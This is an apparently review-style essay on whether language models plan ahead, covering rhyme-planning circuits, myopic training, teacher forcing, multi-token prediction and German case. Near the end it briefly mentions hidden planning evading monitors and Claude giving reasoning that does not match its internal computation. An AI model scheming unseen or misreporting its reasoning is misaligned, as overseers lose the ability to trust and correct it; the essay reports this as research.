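However, their test may also detect the poem's topic. After a line that ends in "night", a model will probably write about darkness or the moon, and that line may well end in "light" even if the model didn't plan the rhyme. The steering directions could also contain some of this topic information, because they are averaged over lines that end in words such as "night" and "light". A stricter test would compare rhyme words that fit the same topic equally well.

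Maar and colleagues found more direct evidence in Gemma 2 9B. They examined four couplets in which steering changed the wording two to five words before the end of the line. In one, about a house built of brick, the second line normally ended in "every trick", but under steering it ended in "sun and rain". Replacing only the outputs of two attention heads with those from the steered run reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect on the first token of the new ending.

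These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually influenced the output only near the end of the second line. The rhyme can therefore affect earlier words in Gemma 2 9B, at least those within a few words of it. The four examples do not show how common this is.

Hanna and Ameisen found traces of similar short-range planning in the larger Qwen-3 models. In a few couplets, the models had features for one particular upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers amplified such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote the whole phrase, including the words that lead up to "night". The result depended heavily on the strength of the amplification.

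### Planning and improvising in the same model

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gave the line about the carrot to Gemma 2 2B, which completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The study looked for internal features that promote a later word and tested each one by suppressing it. A feature counted as planning only if suppressing it removed the later word and changed both the next token and at least one of the words in between. If a feature affected the later word only at the position just before that word, the study classified it as improvisation.

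No feature met the standard for planning. The model seems to have reached "habit" from two kinds of clue, the sound of "grab it" and the idea of compulsion in "had to". Features for "habit" influenced the output only at the last position. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku. The result comes from a single couplet, but it is consistent with Jacopin's much larger experiments on the same model.

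The same model does seem to plan when writing some computer programs. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It wrote the name of the list, a comma, and an instruction to sort by element "1" (Python counts from zero). Features for this "1" were already active before the model wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. The comma is a little like a grammatical form chosen before the word that decides it, because it is correct only if a further instruction follows.

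Across 60 programming tasks, the model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, and it could switch between the two from one token to the next. So the result for one couplet is weak evidence of what a model does elsewhere.

### How the studies fit together

| Study and models | Uses the rhyme sound? | Uses a copy at the line break? | Rhyme affects earlier words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues: Claude 3.5 Haiku | yes | yes, with features for specific words | yes |
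| Maar and colleagues: 23 models, 1B to 32B | yes | clearly only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | yes, though topic may explain part of it |
| Ma and Rui: 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | yes, except the smallest Qwen-3 models | only in Gemma 3 27B | not tested |
| Hanna and Ameisen: Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | yes, most clearly at 8B and 14B | no sign; fetches the sound during line two | little, apart from some short phrases |
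| Jacopin: four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | not tested separately | no | no sign of an effect from the line break |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*: Gemma 2 2B, one couplet | yes | no sign | no |

The studies agree that models use the rhyme sound, and largely agree on which models use the line break. They disagree mainly about the earlier words. Maar et al. and Hanna and Ameisen both tested Qwen-3 models, but the more sensitive test found an effect where the other found almost none.

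Models therefore seem to differ in how far ahead they plan. Haiku can prepare for the last word before it starts the line. The best evidence of planning in open models covers only the last few words of the line, and the smallest models may not prepare for the rhyme at all. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models that have followed.

### Rhyme and German case

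When a model writes the second line of a couplet, the sound it has to match is already in its context. Rhyme is therefore an open requirement, like the participle that must follow *hat*, and a model can meet it by looking back. In *dass sie dem Mann hilft* ("that she helps the man"), however, the model must write *dem* before *hilft*, the verb that requires it. The ability to find a rhyme sound in the previous line is not evidence that a model can anticipate such a verb.

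The words before the rhyme are a closer parallel to grammar that must be settled early. Haiku wrote "like" partly because it predicted "rabbit", just as a model might write *dem* because it predicts *hilft*. The distances are also similar, since "like" comes three words before "rabbit" and *dem* comes two words before *hilft*.

But rhyme leaves a writer more freedom than German articles do. Many different lines can lead to "rabbit", and a model can begin with words that suit almost any ending and choose the rhyme later, as Qwen-3 seems to do. A model writing German has to choose *dem* or *den* as soon as it reaches the article, so it may look ahead for case even if it does not plan its rhymes far ahead.

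German case may also require less detailed information, since a model can choose *dem* if it expects a dative verb, even if it hasn't predicted which one. In the Gemma models, steering worked well toward a sound shared by many words but poorly toward a particular rhyme word.

A German couplet could combine the two problems. After a line that ends in *Haus* ("house"), the next might end in *die Maus* ("the mouse") or *der Strauß* ("the bouquet"). Both rhyme with *Haus*, but *Maus* is feminine and *Strauß* is masculine, so the rhyme does not determine the article. Researchers could strengthen a model's representation of *Maus* at the line break and measure whether *die* becomes more likely before the noun.

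## Does next-word training teach a model to prepare for later words?

Basic training scores a model only on the next token, but it can still reward computation that helps with later words, because training also uses the error on a later token to adjust how the model computes its hidden states at earlier positions.

### How a later error reaches an earlier position

In *dass sie dem Mann hilft* ("that she helps the man"), the model uses the hidden states at *sie* to predict the next token, and uses them again through attention when it processes *dem* and *Mann*. If the model gives *hilft* too low a probability, training traces the error back through every computation that contributed to it, including those at *sie*, and adjusts the parameters.

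Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this as a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the error of the prediction at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters as the model uses them at position $i$. The parameters have the same values at every position, but the formula separates their effects by position. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how a small change in the parameters would change the error. Terms with $j = i$ cover a position's effect on its own prediction, and terms with $j > i$ cover its effect on later ones. The German clause has four predictions after *dass*, which gives four present-error terms and six later-error terms.

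Wu and colleagues consider two explanations for hidden states that help with later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but does help predict later ones. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too, without making the present prediction worse.

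Both pre-caching and breadcrumbs could occur at *sie*, which can mean "she" or "they". Resolving which is meant hardly helps the model choose between *dem* and *den*, but the later choice between *hilft* and *helfen* depends on it, so a model that resolves it at *sie* is pre-caching. Computing at *sie* that a dative verb is likely helps the model choose the article immediately, and the same information remains available as a breadcrumb when the model reaches the verb.

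### Training without the later errors

To distinguish between the two explanations, Wu and colleagues trained a model without the error terms from later positions, a method they call *myopic training*. A myopic model can still use earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts those states to suit later positions. If an ordinary model does much better than a myopic one, pre-caching is probably the reason.

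The first experiment uses an artificial task that requires preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers. At each position, the right answer is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers $x$ with probability $p$, and the current number otherwise. A two-layer network can solve this by computing $\sin(10x)$ as each number arrives and adding up ten of these values later. The current number's sine is never part of the current answer, so computing it early helps only with later answers, which makes it pre-caching. The table gives the error divided by $p$.

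| Training | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0074 | 0.0030 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| Myopic | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.10 |

At $p = 1$, the myopic model scored 1.26, the same as a model that always answers zero. A model trained the ordinary way learned to pre-cache even at $p = 0.01$, where about 90% of the sines are never needed.

The results were different for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design from scratch on short texts. Average surprisal was 3.28 nats with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that could not read earlier positions. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the reduction in surprisal that came from reading earlier positions.

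Another model read the ordinary model's earlier hidden states but was trained only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens reduced the ordinary model's next-token accuracy very little. Both results favor the breadcrumbs explanation.

In the Pythia models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest size tested. Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at this scale. These models started from weights produced by ordinary training, so the gap may partly reflect the difficulty of retraining them.

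### Later tests

These experiments from 2024 used models that are small by today's standards. Two studies from 2026 examined the same question, but neither tested models larger than about two billion parameters.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a much larger gap than in GPT-2. One possible reason is that Rofin and colleagues stopped later errors from training the weights with which attention reads earlier hidden states, while Wu and colleagues allowed this.

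Despite the higher loss, probes could identify each word's part of speech and grammatical role about equally well from both kinds of model. Rofin and colleagues conclude that a model can learn simple syntax without pre-caching. Their probes tested words already in the text, so the result does not show whether a myopic model could anticipate which case a later verb will require.

They also point out a third way for such information to arise. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation that training rewards at one position also runs at others. A German model might learn to recognize when a sentence describes helping because this improves its predictions of verbs, and then do the same at *sie*, even if training never rewarded it there.

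Rofin and colleagues switched off features in Gemma 2 2B one at a time and measured how each affected predictions of the next token and of later ones. They then trained linear probes to predict tokens a few places ahead. The probes relied less on features that mainly affected later predictions than on features that mainly affected the next token. The researchers see this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, the idea that features computed to predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones. However, the result is a correlation in one model, and the model may not use the information that the probes can read.

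In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested whether predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete for space in the same hidden state. They added an extra position after every token. The model made its prediction there, while the original position mainly stored information for later. This lowered the loss at every model size, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

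Some of the gain came from the extra computation. The separated model beat a control model that used the extra position for both jobs by only about 0.02 at every size. The two jobs seem to interfere with each other, but the total gain grew with size because of the extra computation rather than the separation.

### Why early forms are a different case

Pre-caching means preparing information that is useful only at a later position. By contrast, when a word's form depends on a later word, anticipating the likely later word helps the model predict that form now, so the loss term for the current prediction is enough to reward lookahead.

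The four-verb example shows how large this reward can be. The probability of *dem* is 0.4 without context and should rise to about 0.83 after a sentence about a man who has fallen in the street. A model that ignores the context and stays at 0.4 has an average surprisal of 1.22 bits at the article, compared with 0.66 for a model that adjusts. Next-word training therefore imposes a penalty of 0.56 bits for failing to look ahead in such a context, and myopic training would do the same.

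A small gap between ordinary and myopic models is therefore not evidence that models fail to anticipate verbs, and heavy pre-caching would not show that an expected verb influences the article. Pre-caching can still help a model anticipate a verb. To expect *hilft*, a model at *sie* may need information about the fallen man, which an earlier position may have prepared.

### How teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan

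During basic training, the model predicts each word from the correct earlier words in the training text instead of from its own predictions. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that this method, called *teacher forcing*, can prevent a model from learning to look ahead.

Bachmann and Nagarajan are concerned with models that never learn to plan. They distinguish this problem from a more familiar one, that mistakes accumulate as a model writes. With a 1% chance of error per token, a text of 200 tokens has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. But a model that makes such errors may have learned to plan well and only slip in carrying out the plan, in which case software could check its work and backtrack.

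Their example is a path-finding task. Several arms lead away from a central point, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, the start and the goal, and must write the path. The path is easy to trace backward from the goal because each point has only one predecessor. When the model writes the path forward, only the first step is hard, because it must choose the arm that leads to the goal.

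Teacher forcing gives the model the correct first step when it practices the second. The model can then find each later point by looking up the next connection, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the model has learned this shortcut, training on the later points doesn't help it learn to work backward. The remaining error is on the first step, and it falls only if the model gets the entire backward search right.

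Models trained on 200,000 such graphs learned them perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones, choosing the right arm about one time in five when there were five arms. This held for both transformers and Mamba, a different type of network. When the researchers supplied a first step into a wrong arm, the models almost always followed that arm to its end.

Models trained to write the path backward learned the task. Another method replaced the correct earlier points with blanks, which removed the shortcut. It worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not learn even the training examples.

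Later work narrows the claim. Frydenlund's *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* shows that models can learn the task with teacher forcing in other settings. In a *FAQ* about the original paper, Nagarajan writes that the striking failure requires paths that never branch, whereas language does branch, and expects models to succeed if the training graphs vary in complexity. Nagarajan's remaining concern is that shortcuts may waste training data even when a model eventually overcomes them.

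### A German article that is always correct

Teacher forcing has a similar effect on *dass sie dem Mann hilft*. Whenever the model practices predicting *hilft*, the training text already contains the correct *dem*. The model can learn from memory alone to put dative verbs after dative articles, and this gives it no practice in choosing the article.

Partial learning helps a model predict the article, however, unlike the first step in the path task. For example, a model predicts articles better once it associates accidents with the dative. German text also contains many easier cases, such as *Sie hilft dem Mann*, in which the verb comes before the article. Teacher forcing probably makes lookahead slower to learn in German without preventing it.

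Next-word training also gives the model no practice in continuing from its own word choices, because it never scores the model on sentences the model began itself. In the training text, a writer who used *dem* was going to use a dative verb. When generating text, a model may pick *dem* by chance where the context suits *sieht* ("sees"), which takes the accusative. It then has to find a dative verb that still fits the context, perhaps *zusieht* ("watches").

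### Predicting several tokens at once

One remedy is to make the model predict further ahead during training. Gloeckle and colleagues added output layers so that each position predicts the next $n$ tokens:

$$L_n = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

With $n = 4$, the hidden states at *sie* have to help predict *dem*, *Mann*, *hilft* and whatever follows. The model has to estimate *hilft* before seeing *dem*, which marks the case, so it can't use the shortcut. If ten words separated *sie* from the verb, however, the verb would be out of range. After training, the software can discard the extra output layers and generate text as usual.

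Gloeckle and colleagues argue that this loss gives more weight to *choice points*, tokens that are hard to predict and determine what follows. Take $n = 3$ and a series 3, 4, 5, A, B, C, in which only the step from 5 to A is a real choice:

- The position at 5 predicts A, B and C, which all depend on the choice.
- The position at 4 predicts 5, A and B, of which two depend on it.
- The position at 3 predicts 4, 5 and A, of which one depends on it.

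The choice therefore affects 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 terms of the loss, while an ordinary step affects 3. With $n$-token prediction, a choice point affects $n(n+1)/2$ terms and an ordinary step affects $n$, so the choice point gets $(n+1)/2$ times the weight, or 2.5 times for four-token prediction. A German article that commits the writer to a type of verb is a choice point, but a mild one, because many verbs remain possible.

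Gloeckle and colleagues compared models of equal size. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that their seven-billion-parameter models solved on the first attempt.

| Test and amount of training | One token | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, 200 billion tokens | 30.0 | 33.8 |
| HumanEval, 200 billion | 22.8 | 24.0 |
| APPS (introductory), 200 billion | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| MBPP, 1 trillion | 40.7 | 43.1 |
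| HumanEval, 1 trillion | 31.7 | 31.6 |
| APPS (introductory), 1 trillion | 5.4 | 4.3 |

Multi-token training made small models worse but large models better. At 13 billion parameters, models trained this way solved 17% more problems on MBPP and 12% more on HumanEval.

The results for ordinary language were mixed. Summaries improved, but on multiple-choice questions two-token training made no difference and four-token training lowered scores. On school mathematics, two-token training did better than next-token training after 200 billion tokens but worse after 500 billion. None of these tests isolates grammar. DeepSeek nonetheless adopted a version of the method for its third-generation model, according to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025).

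### Training a model to look ahead before it writes

Multi-token prediction changes how a model is trained but not how it generates text. *Thinking into the Future* adds a lookahead stage before the model outputs a token. The model feeds its final hidden state back in as if it were a new token, and repeats this several times. Training teaches each step to predict one of the next real tokens. The steps can attend to one another, so a later step can correct an earlier one before the model writes anything.

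The paper's motivating example resembles a word whose form depends on a later word. In a small Sudoku, the first empty cell could be 1 or 3, but a later cell can only be 3, so the first must be 1. The table shows the accuracy of two-layer models. The "pause" models had the same number of extra positions, but training did not link these to future tokens.

| Task | Ordinary | Pause | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
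| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| Sudoku, 9 × 9 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding a connection in a graph | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Maze | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Adding more layers did not have the same effect. An ordinary 32-layer model reached only 80% on the small Sudoku. Some of the invisible steps kept several digits probable at once, much as a German model could keep several verbs probable. But when the researchers added the method to existing language models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, it did no better overall on mathematics and logic than ordinary training.

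Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, changed only the training text. They copied a passage from later in a text to an earlier point and put special markers around the copy. In German this might give *dass sie [hilft] dem Mann hilft*, with brackets as the markers. The model can then choose the article *dem* based on a verb that has already appeared, as in the easier order for Hölderlin's line. The marked passage acts as a goal, which the model can produce itself when writing or a user can supply.

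They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the path task. With five arms of length five, ordinary training gave 20% accuracy, which is chance. Training with copied passages gave 100%, even when the model wrote the path directly without stating a goal. With two arms of length ten, a model trained on randomly chosen passages stayed at chance (50%) when it wrote the path directly but reached 91% when it first wrote its own goal.

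In the same study, a three-billion-parameter Llama model solved the easier graphs with ordinary training, which further limits Bachmann and Nagarajan's result. The model still failed on graphs with twenty arms or longer paths.

The training helped less with stories. When the new model wrote toward a stated goal, GPT-4, used as a judge, chose its stories over those of an ordinary model prompted with examples 76.5% of the time. But when both models wrote without goals, GPT-4 chose the new model's stories only 40% of the time, so the training may have slightly harmed ordinary writing.

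### Training on the model's own text

Reinforcement learning removes teacher forcing. The model writes a complete text, and training makes its tokens more or less likely depending on the text's score. The score can therefore reward a good early choice whose benefit appears only later, much like the future value in the energy-based argument.

Nagarajan agrees in the *FAQ* that this could help a model solve the path task, but asks whether it can teach skills the model lacks entirely and what happens when rewards are very rare. In the path task with five arms, a model that guesses reaches the goal a fifth of the time, so training would have successes to reinforce.

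For German articles, the effect would depend on what the score measures. A score for grammar alone would not reward choosing the verb early, because a model can write *dem* or *den* at random and then add a verb that fits. A score for meaning could reward it. For example, if the clause has to say that she helps the man, and the model tends to use *helfen*, which requires *dem*, writing *den* first makes a high score less likely.

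### Drafting before the answer

Many current models write reasoning text before they answer. If that text contains "verb: *helfen*, dative", the model can use the note when it writes *dem* and no longer has to anticipate the verb. This helps only if the notes give the verb before *dem*. If they contain a draft that begins *dass sie dem*, the model has to choose *dem* before writing the verb, just as it would in the final sentence.

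Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical work showing that next-word training can teach otherwise unlearnable tasks if the training text first spells out each intermediate step. They see no conflict with their own result, because the model in their path task has to find the backward path before its first token, and the training text doesn't include the steps for finding it.

### Writing in another order

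Text diffusion models do not write from left to right. A common type starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order, so it could write *hilft* first and then choose *dem* to match. *Thinking into the Future* cites large gains for diffusion models on Sudoku. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that a masked model, which learns by filling gaps, reliably solved the path task.

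Such a model can make a mistake that a left-to-right model avoids, because it normally draws each word separately when it fills several blanks in the same round. In the four-verb example, *dem* has a probability of 0.4, and the verbs that require it together have the same probability. The article and the verb would therefore clash with a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so almost half the clauses would be ungrammatical. The model can prevent this by filling in the verb in one round and the article in the next.

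## Do models merely predict the next word?

People who say that language models merely predict the next word may mean any of four things.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The model outputs one token at a time | true by design of every autoregressive model |
| Its training consisted only of predicting the next token | true of basic training, false of most models in use |
| Its internal computation concerns only the next token | a question for experiments |
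| It therefore cannot plan or understand | an inference that depends on evidence and on what the two verbs mean |

### Output and training

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a large language model as "a machine that predicts the next token". This describes the output correctly but doesn't explain how the model makes its prediction. People also speak one word at a time, but the Japanese speakers tested by Momma and colleagues had apparently chosen the verb before they said its object.

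Most models in use are trained on more than next-token prediction. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts "next-token predictor" as a description of the mechanism but not as a complete account of the finished product. Developers then train the model on sample instructions and responses and on human ratings of its answers, which changes the same parameters that store its knowledge. They may also connect it to other software. GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

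The word "predict" fits only loosely once further training has rewarded a model for answers that people like. A base model's probability of 0.4 for *dem* is an estimate of how often German texts continue that way. After the further training, the model's probabilities also reflect which choices earned good ratings.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue that such training changes what a model is. They compare language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its maker adapted it for children. Developers similarly adapt models to answer questions and give advice. WD-40, by contrast, is still a water displacer, although many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker seems never to have adapted it for that purpose.

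This argument is about what a model is for, and it doesn't settle how the model computes. Under this argument, a base model is still just a next-token predictor, but in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, the base versions of Qwen-3 did slightly better at choosing "an" than the versions with further training.

### Later words inside the model

The claim that a model's computation concerns only the next token can mean either that everything the model computes serves its next prediction or that the model represents nothing about any later words.

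After "Someone who handles financial records is", the larger Qwen-3 models use features for "accountant" to choose "an". These features represent a word beyond the next one, so models don't represent only the next token. But the features also help predict the next token, so everything a model computes could still serve that prediction. This was nearly true in the small models that Wu and colleagues trained, when they processed ordinary text.

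Next-word training itself rewards such lookahead, as an Anthropic researcher points out in a comment quoted in the LessWrong post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. The researcher's example is Claude answering "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this point to longer stretches of text. It proves that if a test can distinguish a model's $k$-token continuations from real ones, the model's average next-token surprisal can still be reduced. Suppose a model gives *dem* a probability of 0.5 where 0.4 is correct. A test that counts articles over many clauses would detect the error, and correcting it would lower the average surprisal at the article from 1.00 to 0.97 bits.

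A model trained to predict the next word may therefore still plan ahead. Correct grammar doesn't prove that it does, since a writer can pick the article first, then choose a noun to fit it, and still produce perfect German. *Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review* illustrates the problem with two robots that each go one mile north every day. One has the goal of reaching the North Pole and the other doesn't, but they behave the same way.

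A model's mistakes are also unreliable evidence that it lacks an ability, as Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deflating Deflationism*. A model may miscount the r's in "strawberry" because it receives the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. Similarly, the mid-sized Qwen-3 models often failed to write "an" even though they already had a connection from noun to article.

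Grzankowski, Downes and Forber's second argument fits these results better than the one about Play-Doh. They compare the phrase "just next-token prediction" to the view that evolution is only about genes, which leaves out how genes work together in a genome and an organism. Their example is two language models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so this description cannot explain why the baseball model is bad at describing how to whisk an egg.

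Larger Qwen-3 models are better at writing "an" before "accountant", which depends on whether they represent the noun before writing the article. The claim that models merely predict the next word cannot explain this improvement.

### Anthropic's interpretation of the rhymes

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) concludes that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", based on experiments in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line of verse to lead up to a last word it had already planned. It calls the result powerful evidence that models may think much further ahead than one word, even though they are trained to output one word at a time.

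TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presented the finding as contrary to the view that AI models are just sophisticated autocomplete. The finding does contradict the claim that a model represents only the next word, since "rabbit" was active at the line break, seven words before Claude wrote it. But Claude still outputs one token at a time, and its basic training was next-token prediction.

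It is unclear how common such planning is. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, Batson, one of the researchers, guessed that it is "probably happening all over the place," but Hanna and Ameisen later found that even their 14-billion-parameter model rarely planned several tokens ahead. Anthropic also acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and that some mechanisms it finds may be artifacts of the tools.

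### Stochastic parrots and understanding

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument that language models do not understand, and the argument has little to do with predicting one word at a time. It starts from the idea that a language pairs forms with meanings. The paper argues that a model never has access to meaning, because its training text contains only forms, and that its output has no communicative intent behind it and no model of the world or of the reader's mind. Readers find the text coherent because they are used to interpreting language as something a person meant. The paper uses "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches together forms from its training text according to probability, "without any reference to meaning".

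Grzankowski, Downes and Forber point out that predicting the next word is different from parroting. A next-word predictor could in principle use meaning, and real parrots imitate sounds without predicting anything.

The experiments on articles count against one part of Bender and colleagues' parrot description, the claim that models stitch words together haphazardly. A model that picks "an" because it expects "accountant" is not doing that. But the experiments don't refute the claim about meaning, because a model can learn from text alone that "accountant" starts with a vowel, or that *helfen* takes the dative, without knowing what accounting or helping is.

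German case is a somewhat harder test, because the choice between *dem* and *den* can depend on whether the man in the story needs help. Choosing correctly would show that the model uses information about the situation. A defender of the parrot view could still reply that the model has only learned which words tend to occur together.

*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) argues instead that a system that predicts very well must understand in some sense, because predicting a token can require any amount of understanding. When most people first hear of next-token prediction, they imagine guessing the next word of a story about a monkey. The paper contrasts this with guessing the next word in a passage of geometry.

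The two sides partly disagree about what understanding is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the field as deeply divided, recounts Stevan Harnad's objection that a person who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary finds only more symbols, and that symbols must at some point connect to something outside language. Lin separates this human kind of understanding, which is based on experience and a body, from *functional* understanding, the ability to use information appropriately across tasks. Lin thinks current models have a good deal of functional understanding in limited areas but lack the human kind. Experiments on grammar can add evidence only about functional understanding.

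Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues examine the argument that language models can't have minds because they are trained to predict the next word, and find it inconclusive. They defend attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to models in some cases, but urge more caution about consciousness.

### LeCun's case against autoregressive models

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, has argued for years that autoregressive models cannot plan. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, gave a formula for the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct:

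$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

Here $e$ is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that the whole answer is correct shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer. Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this accumulation of mistakes from a failure to learn planning. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" without a major redesign, and repeated the claim a year and a half later (LeCun, 2025).

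Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that a model cannot recover from them. Early forms show why these assumptions matter. A model that writes *dem* where the context suits *sieht* can still finish with *zusieht*, so *dem* is not yet an error in LeCun's sense. But the chance of an error at the verb now depends on the article, so a constant $e$ describes it poorly.

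LeCun also objected in 2024 that these models perform a fixed number of computational steps per token. This limit is real, as the theorem about logical formulas showed, but a model can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps before its answer.

The 2024 lecture listed reasoning, mathematics and tool use among the things autoregressive models are not good for. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) accepted that AI systems write code, prove theorems and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why they still can't clear a dinner table. He now argued that agents based on language models go straight from a situation to an action and cannot predict what the action would lead to. He said real planning requires a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of actions, and a search for actions that accomplish the task.

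Dubois (2026), in the draft opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, replies that LeCun confuses a model's interface, which is its tokens, with its internal representation of the world, which is in its hidden states. The main example is OthelloGPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe can read the position of the pieces from the model's hidden states with more than 99% accuracy.

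Dubois also argues that every language model formally counts as a world model, because the state is the text so far, the only action is to add a token, and the consequence is a longer text. This proves little, since predicting that an added token makes a text longer is trivial. The evidence from hidden states is stronger, but a model can represent a situation without searching for the best action. Dubois cites Dong and colleagues' finding that hidden states contain a rough plan of the whole answer, but changing those states had little effect in Hanna and Ameisen's version of the animal test.

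Contrary to a common argument, writing one token at a time does not prevent a model from looking ahead, because a model can represent more internally than it has output. A model that has output only *dem* may already represent a dative verb. Dubois agrees with LeCun that current language models cannot plan with a full world model, one that predicts the effects of actions in the world.

### Is "planning" too strong a word?

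A reader could accept all the results about "an" and still object to the word "planning", because the "accountant" features become active just before the article and there is no sign that the model evaluated any alternatives.

Hanna and Ameisen's general description of planning supports this objection. To them, planning is reasoning about which actions to take, and in which order, to achieve a goal. But their causal definition requires only forward and backward planning, and a model can meet it without comparing options.

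LeCun's account implies a more demanding definition. The model would need to consider at least two courses of action, predict where each leads, and choose the one whose outcome best serves a goal. In German, it might represent both *dass sie dem Mann hilft* and *dass sie den Mann unterstützt*, judge which clause better suits the text, and choose *dem* or *den* to match.

| Finding | Causal definition | Weighing alternatives against a goal |
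|---|---|---|
| Probes that predict later tokens or features of an answer | not shown | not shown |
| Qwen-3: "a" or "an", "is" or "are" | met in the larger models | not shown |
| Qwen-3: Chinese measure words | partly met | not shown |
| Qwen-3: rhyming couplets | mostly forward planning only | not shown |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku: rhyming couplets | met in some poems | two candidate words, but no sign of a comparison |

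Haiku comes closest to the demanding definition in the couplets, because "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. But the experiment doesn't show that Haiku worked out a line for each word and preferred one.

Claude's behavior in another Anthropic experiment looks more like the pursuit of a goal. When researchers gave it a hard problem with a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backward from the hint, as in backward planning, and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. However, the prompt already supplied the answer, so Claude did not have to anticipate it, and the result is not evidence that Claude compared several routes.

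A model can also write out alternatives in its reasoning text, such as *helfen* and *unterstützen*, compare the two clauses and pick one, while still producing one token at a time. This would be planning in the demanding sense if the comparison determined the choice. That needs checking, because in Anthropic's experiments Claude sometimes described doing a calculation that the researchers found no trace of inside the model.

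For German articles, "lookahead" is a safer word than "planning" because it covers both a model that has already selected *hilft* and one that only predicts some dative verb. This matters because Hanna and Ameisen study hidden planning partly as a safety risk. A model that plans without writing its plan down could work toward secret goals without monitors noticing. A feature that changes "a" to "an" is not evidence of such scheming, but a reader who takes "planning" in its everyday sense could think it is.

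### What small models can show

The detailed evidence comes from models far weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters, citing the lack of open transcoders for large models. Lindsey and colleagues studied a lightweight model from October 2024. The work is also slow, and in 2025 Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

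The age and size of these models limit the negative results more than the positive ones. One model that uses "accountant" to choose "an" is enough to refute the claim that next-word predictors cannot look ahead. But the weak planning in Qwen-3's couplets is little evidence about the strongest current models, because planning increased with model size in the Qwen-3 family.

Stronger models may not plan everywhere. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and they argue that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with tasks that are common and matter most for the training loss. German case is common in German text, but German may be only a small part of a multilingual model's training data. A separate experiment is therefore needed to test whether a current model looks ahead to choose *dem*.
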